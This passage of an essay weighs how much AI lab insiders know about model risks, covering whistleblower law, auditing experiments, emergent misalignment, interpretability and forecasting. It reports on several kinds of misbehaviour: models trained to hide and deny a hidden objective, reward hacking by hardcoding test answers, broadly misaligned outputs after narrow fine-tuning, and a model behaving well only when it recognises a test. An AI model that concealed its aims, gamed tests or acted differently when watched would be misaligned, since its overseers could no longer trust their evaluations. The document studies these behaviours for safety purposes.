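|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Safety staff for dangers; all employees for violations | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Current and former employees |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses and violations of law |
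| Protection for going public | Not explicit | In some circumstances | No |

Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill will probably not protect people who report fears of highly speculative future harm. It would therefore help an employee who reports a worrying test result more than one like Kokotajlo, who specialized in forecasting at OpenAI.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* page, updated in June 2026, listed no action since. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called the amendment the proposal's best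 chance of reaching a vote, and in late August they were still urging Congress to strengthen it. In November Singer and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with how to govern frontier AI.

Congress could also weaken the protection that California already offers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so whether its whistleblower rules survived would depend on the wording of any such bill.

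## Experiments on what a model's makers can learn about it

Laws that protect insiders are useful only if the insiders know something worth reporting. It is unclear how much they can know about an AI model, because nobody can read its parameters like a program. But labs can test this in a way that Thiokol and AECL could not. Researchers can deliberately give a model a bad aim and ask colleagues who don't know the aim to find it. The researchers know the right answer, which nobody did in the missile study, so they can tell whether their colleagues succeed.

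### A model trained to hide its aim

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where the scoring was faulty. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these faults and to conceal its aim when asked about it.

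Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break the activity into many patterns that researchers can then try to label. The researchers later compared eight techniques when they already knew the answer. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a research round-up, searching the data and using sparse autoencoders worked best, though keyword searches helped only people who already knew what to look for.

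The data helped so much because it explained the model's quirks. A customer might notice that the model puts chocolate in odd places, but this looks harmless. Someone who finds a document saying that reward models give high scores to chocolate can explain the quirk and look for others of the same kind.

The result is only weak evidence that insiders see more. If access made no difference and one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team without access. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained written descriptions of the faults that the model had learned to exploit. A real model could pick up a bad aim from millions of examples even if none of them described it. And the winning teams were specialists who had set time aside to investigate. Most employees of a lab have never searched its training data, so working there does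 not by itself give them this advantage.

### Later audits with more models

A test with four teams and one model cannot show which kind of access matters, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, mainly from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with documents that described it and in others with sample conversations that showed it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

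The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
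| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for a simulated user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best methods did not require looking inside the model. The second of the three tricks in the table works because a language model can continue any text, including the user's side of a conversation. Developers had trained the models to keep their secrets when replying as an assistant, but not when writing as a user. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with it rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read its internal activity helped. But when the agent made it write users' messages, the users it wrote as said they worked at Anthropic,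 which gave the agent a hypothesis to test.

Outsiders could in principle use the same methods, though companies do not always let customers control a model's input so freely. The tools that read internal activity did help with some models. On a model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. Two of the methods that needed only varied prompts raised this to 15 of 16.

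The agent often saw a clue and still missed the problem. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoders picked out patterns in the model related to the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The Therac-20's blown fuses had been the same sort of clue. A more capable investigator might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that the help an agent gets in using a tool matters as much as the tool itself, though they thought this might become less true as agents improve.

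Their results also cast doubt on the 2025 success of Marks and colleagues, who had used documents to train their model. Models trained that way were the easiest to audit. The hardest had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On those models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a naturally misaligned one would resemble.

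Some experiments have gone better for people with access to a model's internals. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three odd aims in Mistral and Qwen models, including promotion of an imaginary dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The method ranked the pattern for the planted aim first in all six paired runs. But it compared ordinary conversations with ones in which the aim was already visible, and anybody reading the latter would probably have noticed it too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which investigators who could examine models' internals still misjudged most of the models they were given.

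### Training on bad code, and what came of it

In all these experiments, someone had planted the bad behaviour on purpose. Unintended behaviour is more worrying for a lab, and the best-known example was discovered by accident.

Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for Nazis. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The effect is now called emergent misalignment, and Nature published the work in January 2026.

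One comparison suggested that the insecure code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. The researchers trained another model on the same kind of code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. That model did not become broadly misaligned.

Before the results of training a model on 6,000 examples of bad code were published, AI safety researchers rated how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real results with other possible ones. They rated the real ones very surprising. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that the experts failed to predict the result and that the survey was pre-registered, meaning the researchers running it fixed their plan before collecting answers. The survey did not compare lab staff with outside academics,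 so it cannot show which group would have done better. But it is evidence against the claim that expertise in AI was enough to foresee this failure mode, since an engineer who understood why a model behaves as it does should have been able to predict the effect of the bad code.

OpenAI had not warned of the effect either. Betley's team worked outside the company and had no access to GPT-4o's weights. They used an OpenAI service that lets paying customers train the company's models on their own examples. As at the hospital in Tyler, the users found the fault by doing something the makers had apparently not tried.

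Other researchers soon found that training on data other than code could also cause emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a team at Imperial College London had trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. All three datasets produced emergent misalignment at higher rates than the insecure code.

### Rival explanations

Researchers have since proposed several explanations. A group at OpenAI, which did have access to the internals, used sparse autoencoders to examine models before and after the extra training. They found patterns that they associated with a "misaligned persona", and adjusting these patterns strengthened or weakened the bad behaviour. On this account, the model has learned from human writing what villains are like, and training on harmful code makes it imitate one.

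*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that the extra training removed the model's inhibitions without giving it bad aims. It describes a repeat of the experiment on GPT-4o in which the model, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, said in one answer that it would make kindness mandatory. Gentle answers like this make it harder to say that the model had acquired a consistent evil character, but a few of them don't refute Betley and colleagues, who found misaligned answers only some of the time.

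A third explanation is that, during training, a general shift towards harmful answers may reduce the model's error on the bad examples more efficiently than a change confined to code. Broad misbehaviour would then be easier for the model to learn.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account and point to the form of the training data. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average in the cases they compared. Earlier work had suggested that different harmful datasets all push a model's internal activity in much the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, but found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code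 direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

Some reported effects may come from how researchers measure them. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Although the researchers controlled every step of the training, they initially missed that the good and bad examples differed in length. After they corrected for this, the quick realignment largely disappeared, and they could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and aligned again.

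In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* described the cause of the broad effect as still contested. It also cited evidence that the measured rate changes a good deal when a different judge scores the same answers. The effect itself is not in much doubt, since it has appeared in many families and sizes of model. But almost two years after its discovery, even the people with the most access have not settled what causes it.

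### Whether anyone can now predict it

People can make useful predictions from an incomplete explanation. For example, the statisticians who fitted a curve to the O-ring record could estimate the risk without knowing much about rubber.

Li and colleagues found something comparable for emergent misalignment. When a model reads a question, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. They calculated the average point for the questions in the harmful training data, then measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from it:

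distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. These measurements used the original model, before any harmful training. After the training, the model gave more harmful answers to questions close to the average than to distant ones. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation and 0 is no correlation.

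That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the result from the best-performing layer of the model. Still, the correlation held across many layers, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before the narrow training could predict how a model would score afterwards.

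This tells a developer which questions a harmful dataset will affect. A lab would more often want to know whether a dataset that looks acceptable is harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question described a model, a set of training data and a type of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, and asked whether the training would make that behaviour significantly more common.

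Leading AI models did about as well as chance when simply asked for a forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Models asked to forecast the effect of training on themselves did worse than chance. If a model's parameters contain information about how training would change it, asking the model did not reveal that information.

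Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster from four measurements. An AI agent read the training data and scored how strongly the data pushed towards the behaviour being predicted and towards bad behaviour of any kind. The other two measurements were how often the predicted behaviour had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. They combined the four with logistic regression, the method the statisticians had used on the O-rings. They trained the forecaster on results from 12 weaker models and tested it on 5 stronger ones, using new datasets. It was right 69.7 per cent of the time on the balanced test.

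In practice bad cases would be rarer, because only about 22 per cent of the original cases turned out badly. If the forecaster were about 70 per cent accurate on both good and bad cases, then in 100 cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 bad ones and raise about 23 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. That might be good enough for choosing which datasets to inspect more closely, but it would not justify training on everything that passed. The questions also relied on multiple-choice tests to measure misbehaviour. When the researchers removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, the models improved on those tests but not clearly in open conversation.

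The effect that surprised experts in 2025 is now partly predictable, mostly because of careful measurement across many models. Academics did much of this work on models with public weights, which did not require a job at a frontier lab. For a lab's unreleased models, though, only its own staff have the activations and training data that these methods require.

### What interpretability researchers gave up, and what they kept

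The surest way for builders to understand the mechanism would be to work out what the parameters do. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into parts that people can understand and then describe how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted its focus from that goal to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

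Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems.

One of Lindsey's reasons was a growing need to examine models' internal activity. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers will have to look at internal activity directly.

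When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity connected with this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The true rate in ordinary use may be different, since the subtraction worked only partly and may have had side effects. But the rise showed that the zero was not reliable evidence of how the model behaves outside tests. A tester who could only send the model messages would have had great difficulty discovering this.

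The most promising newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of activations into a short written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which encourages informative descriptions.

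Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it was in a test, although the model had not written this. AI agents with the tool also did better than other agents at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to the model's training data. This partly answers the worry that auditors succeed only when the training data reveals the misalignment.

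This training does not check whether a description is true, so a description can contain enough correct information for the second copy to do its job and still include a false statement. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) worked on reducing such false claims. Mossing had helped to develop the original method. They found that longer training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. According to Lindsey, tools that turn activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

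Some researchers in the field remain hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had come to believe that a neural network packs unrelated ideas into the same neuron when it runs out of room. One famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that the field misread such examples and that ordinary flaws in older networks caused much of the confusion.

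Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his employer would benefit if it were true. Even if he is right about neurons, a developer who knew what each one responds to would still not know what the billions of connections between them will do in a new situation. The designers of the O-ring joint were familiar with every part of it and still misjudged how it would move. But if Cammarata's view is correct, Anthropic and DeepMind may have given up on full understanding too early.

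### A long conversation with LaMDA

Without tools like these, people who work with a model mostly learn about it by talking to it. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, said publicly that it was sentient. He had talked with it for months, and its replies described feelings and a fear of being switched off. Google and most scientists rejected the claim, and Google later dismissed him.

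As an insider, Lemoine had far more experience with LaMDA than the public did, but his evidence could not show whether it had feelings. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people constantly describe their feelings, so it was likely to produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. If such replies are equally likely either way, no number of them should change a listener's estimate of the odds. Lemoine could repeat a conversation, but he had no separate instrument to check what the words meant, whereas Fritz Hager at the Tyler hospital could repeat a sequence of keystrokes and then measure the dose with a detector.

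### Whether the field is closer to psychology than to engineering

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit contract, testified to the New York City Council in October 2026. He called the field "more like psychology than engineering" because developers train or grow AI systems and do not really design them (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

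The comparison with psychology fits emergent misalignment best. Several theories compete to explain it, the measured size of the effect depends on who scores the answers, and the best forecasts rest on past rates and broad ratings. A psychologist trying to predict which teenagers will commit crimes faces similar problems. The shuttle engineers also had conflicting tests and a mechanism they half understood, so the contrast with engineering is not sharp. But they could separately measure the springiness of cold rubber, which explained why the joint leaked. Li and colleagues' distance between questions may turn out to be a similar quantity, but so far it predicts where the harm will appear better than it explains why.

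The audits fit the comparison with psychology less well. An investigator at a lab can restart a model from the same state thousands of times, search everything it was trained on, and change one part of its internal activity to see what happens. No psychologist can do any of this with a patient. These advantages helped three teams find a hidden aim in 2025, and they exposed the false result from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model is unreleased, almost only insiders have them. But the agents in *AuditBench* often did better by asking cleverly varied questions than by looking inside the model, and such questioning is much closer to how a good interviewer works.

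Kokotajlo concluded from the comparison that AI companies are unusually likely to believe they have solved a safety problem when they have only covered it up. The Sonnet tests show how that could happen. The model scored zero, which is the result a lab would hope for, but a model that had really improved would have scored the same. Anthropic's staff were suspicious enough to check whether the improvement was real, and they had a tool for doing so.

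## Forecasts of AI progress by people near and far from the work

Many insider warnings are about AI models that nobody has built yet. Like David Parnas's judgement of the missile-defence software, these warnings are forecasts, so the hidden-aim experiments cannot test them. But AI progresses fast enough that researchers can check many forecasts within a year or two and compare the accuracy of people close to the work with that of everyone else.

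### The case that insiders are only months ahead

In late 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Until then, most of the industry had expected that training larger models on more data would keep producing better models for the foreseeable future. Several prominent insiders now said that progress would have to come from something else. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, took this reversal as a reason to stop trusting industry leaders' forecasts, writing that the leaders were "not significantly better informed than the rest of us".

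They accepted that insiders can see unreleased models. But they thought this access put insiders at most a few months ahead of everybody else, because many companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models' weights. They also thought universities had as much AI expertise as companies. In any case, they argued, most AI forecasts extend a trend, which does not take deep expertise.

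They also thought commercial interest distorts what insiders say. One example was Ilya Sutskever, a leading advocate of larger models, who had declared the age of scaling over. By then he ran a startup with far less money than OpenAI or Google, and he had to convince investors that it could still compete.

The point about incentives is a good one, but it applies better to executives than to their engineers. An employee who risks losing valuable shares by criticising the company, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, has a financial reason to stay quiet.

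Insiders' private information could be very valuable for a warning about the next release but nearly worthless for a prediction about the 2030s. Suppose insiders are three months ahead. They have already seen half of the period that a six-month forecast covers, but only about 8 per cent of the period that a three-year forecast covers.

### What Anthropic's private data showed

Some of the best evidence about how much labs know privately comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys and data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems.

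Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

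If the central estimate is right, a three-month lead now represents about as much progress as a six-month lead used to. The sceptics could therefore be right about the length of the lead in months but still underestimate what insiders have seen.

Anthropic had facts that outsiders lacked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Someone who had seen all of it would know much more than the public but might still not know how fast AI was improving.

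Anthropic's public statements also sounded more certain than its private ones. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly be more than twofold. The summary that most people read left out this doubt.

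The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and had not seen the unredacted report. An outsider could therefore reach a firm view from published documents, but only because other outsiders had been given access and had published their conclusions.

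Internal data can also make AI look less advanced than outsiders suppose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest task AI can complete with 80 per cent success. Estimates extrapolated from public benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, so part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. But anyone relying on the benchmarks would have badly overestimated how much of the labs' everyday work AI could do.

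### Knowing the model and knowing the world

Kapoor and Narayanan no longer focus mainly on whether progress might slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and say they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

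They disagree with many AI executives mainly about what happens outside the lab. They expect people and organisations to change slowly, and they expect this to determine the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

If they are right, a lab employee's knowledge is often about the wrong subject. Someone who knows exactly when a model will be able to design a drug has no special insight into how long the trials will take. This weakens step 2 of the original argument, that what builders see bears on how the system can fail. It is less of a problem for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. For example, a model could break into a computer network without any change in how hospitals or regulators work.

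### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared people who know a lot about AI with people who are good at forecasting. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament on the risks of human extinction and other catastrophes. The tournament had 169 forecasters, according to Hadshar (2023) in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the rest were mostly specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

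The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups still disagreed after months of argument.

The AI specialists included academics and people at research organisations, many of whom had never worked on a frontier model, so "AI specialist" does not mean "lab employee". People who already worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks, so the gap may partly reflect who becomes a specialist.

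Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but 38 shorter-term questions had been settled by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. On AI, both groups expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute reported how much probability they had given to the scores that AI actually achieved on three benchmarks:

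| Benchmark | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

When the probabilities in each column are multiplied, the specialists gave the combined result about 17 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same burst of progress produced all three results, so they should count as little more than one surprise, and the ratio is much weaker evidence for the specialists than it would be if the results were independent. A forecaster can also be right about test scores but wrong about extinction, which depends partly on what people do with AI and whether they can control it.

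### The expert panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that began in 2025. Few of its experts are insiders. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 of the 277 experts who responded worked in industry, a category that covers much more than frontier labs. The others were academic computer scientists, economists and staff of policy organisations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals. This counts against the idea that being closer to the technology changes what people predict, though grouping all industry professionals together could obscure a difference between frontier-lab staff and everybody else.

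The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. The best model at the start of the survey could manage 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these median forecasts:

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI will manage 8-hour tasks |
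|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Before the survey closed, METR measured one of Anthropic's models at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the forecasters had expected by December had happened by early May.

The superforecasters were now more aggressive than the experts, and had raised their ratings of AI's importance by more. Both groups had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and did so again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing more than half of the gap. The superforecasters could change their minds based on published results, without working at a lab.

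Experts and superforecasters both put an 80 per cent chance on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The wording is awkward because each answer depends on the person's view of the other panellists as well as of AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a similar complaint about another of the panel's questions.

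### Whether lab leaders have forecast better

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

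Some of the experts' forecasts were far off. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

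This counts against Narayanan and colleagues' earlier claim that it is folly to trust industry leaders' forecasts. But it covers only one period, and progress was unusually fast then, which favors whoever makes the boldest predictions. Executives who always predict rapid progress because it helps them raise money would have scored well too. The same optimism produced poor forecasts in the self-driving car industry for most of the 2010s. Todd's scoring was also informal, and Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might reach human level by 2030.

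The managers' success may not have come from private knowledge either. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted an extremely rapid takeoff. Its writers later estimated that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as they described. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a year before publication, so any private information he had was getting old. He may have gained a more lasting sense there of how quickly the work was moving, but not all of his co-authors had worked at a lab.

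The scenario's accuracy also depends on the measure. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion. But Naam estimates that the scenario's figures for the length of tasks AI can do inside a lab are more than 100 times those reported by OpenAI and Google.

### What lab researchers and academics told interviewers

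*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 to find out why people near and far from the work disagree. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews mainly covered whether AI would learn to do AI research and so speed up its own development.

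Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lab researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while the academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one lab researcher expected change to be gradual.

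A former lab researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience. People inside the labs had seen several rounds of arguments that progress would stop, and every round turned out to be wrong. That record is a good reason to distrust the next such argument, but most of the evidence was public, so an academic who had followed the published models over the same years could have noticed the same thing.

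The two groups also worked under different pressures. Lab researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One academic said that people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics might fear losing funding. Commercial incentives can distort what insiders say, as Narayanan and colleagues argued, but academics have their own incentives to be sceptical.

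Some of those interviewed pointed out that firm believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the labs. Lab staff could therefore hold different views even if the job taught them nothing. Many participants also said that their colleagues thought much as they did, so agreement among ten researchers from one lab may be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately.

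The study cannot separate these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 accepted. Those who already found the subject important may have been more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. One researcher devised the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The researchers present the interviews as a description of people's reasons and do not claim to measure opinion across the field.

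Events since then have supported the lab researchers on the direction of progress, at least if METR is right that AI is now speeding up work at Anthropic. It is still unclear whether this will lead to runaway progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but its evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, while the academics' doubts were largely about original ideas.

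### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR's 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether programmers know if AI saves them time. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

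This is strong evidence against step 3, that people close to a system can correctly interpret what they see. Skilled programmers judging their own work immediately after doing it were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hurt. But the outside experts whom METR asked to predict the result overestimated AI's benefit even more, with economists expecting time savings of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

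The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR also thought the results probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Programmers who felt faster with AI may have been right by then, but the first trial shows that they would have felt faster even if AI had not sped them up.

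### Staff opinion as safety evidence

Labs nevertheless use such impressions to judge whether a model is dangerous. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has considered whether a model could do the job of a junior AI researcher, since that could greatly speed up AI development.

By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, because the model had done so well on most of them. Anthropic said in the system card that it had relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

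A staff survey is useful here because researchers who use a model all day see it lose track of a long project or misjudge which experiment matters, and automated tests can easily miss such failures. But Anthropic surveyed only 16 people. Even if it had picked them at random, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17 per cent of its staff holding the opposite view. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty but would not show that the majority was right, because colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other can make the same mistake.

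The answers were less reassuring two months later. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that 1 of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6. It did not hold those discussions this time.

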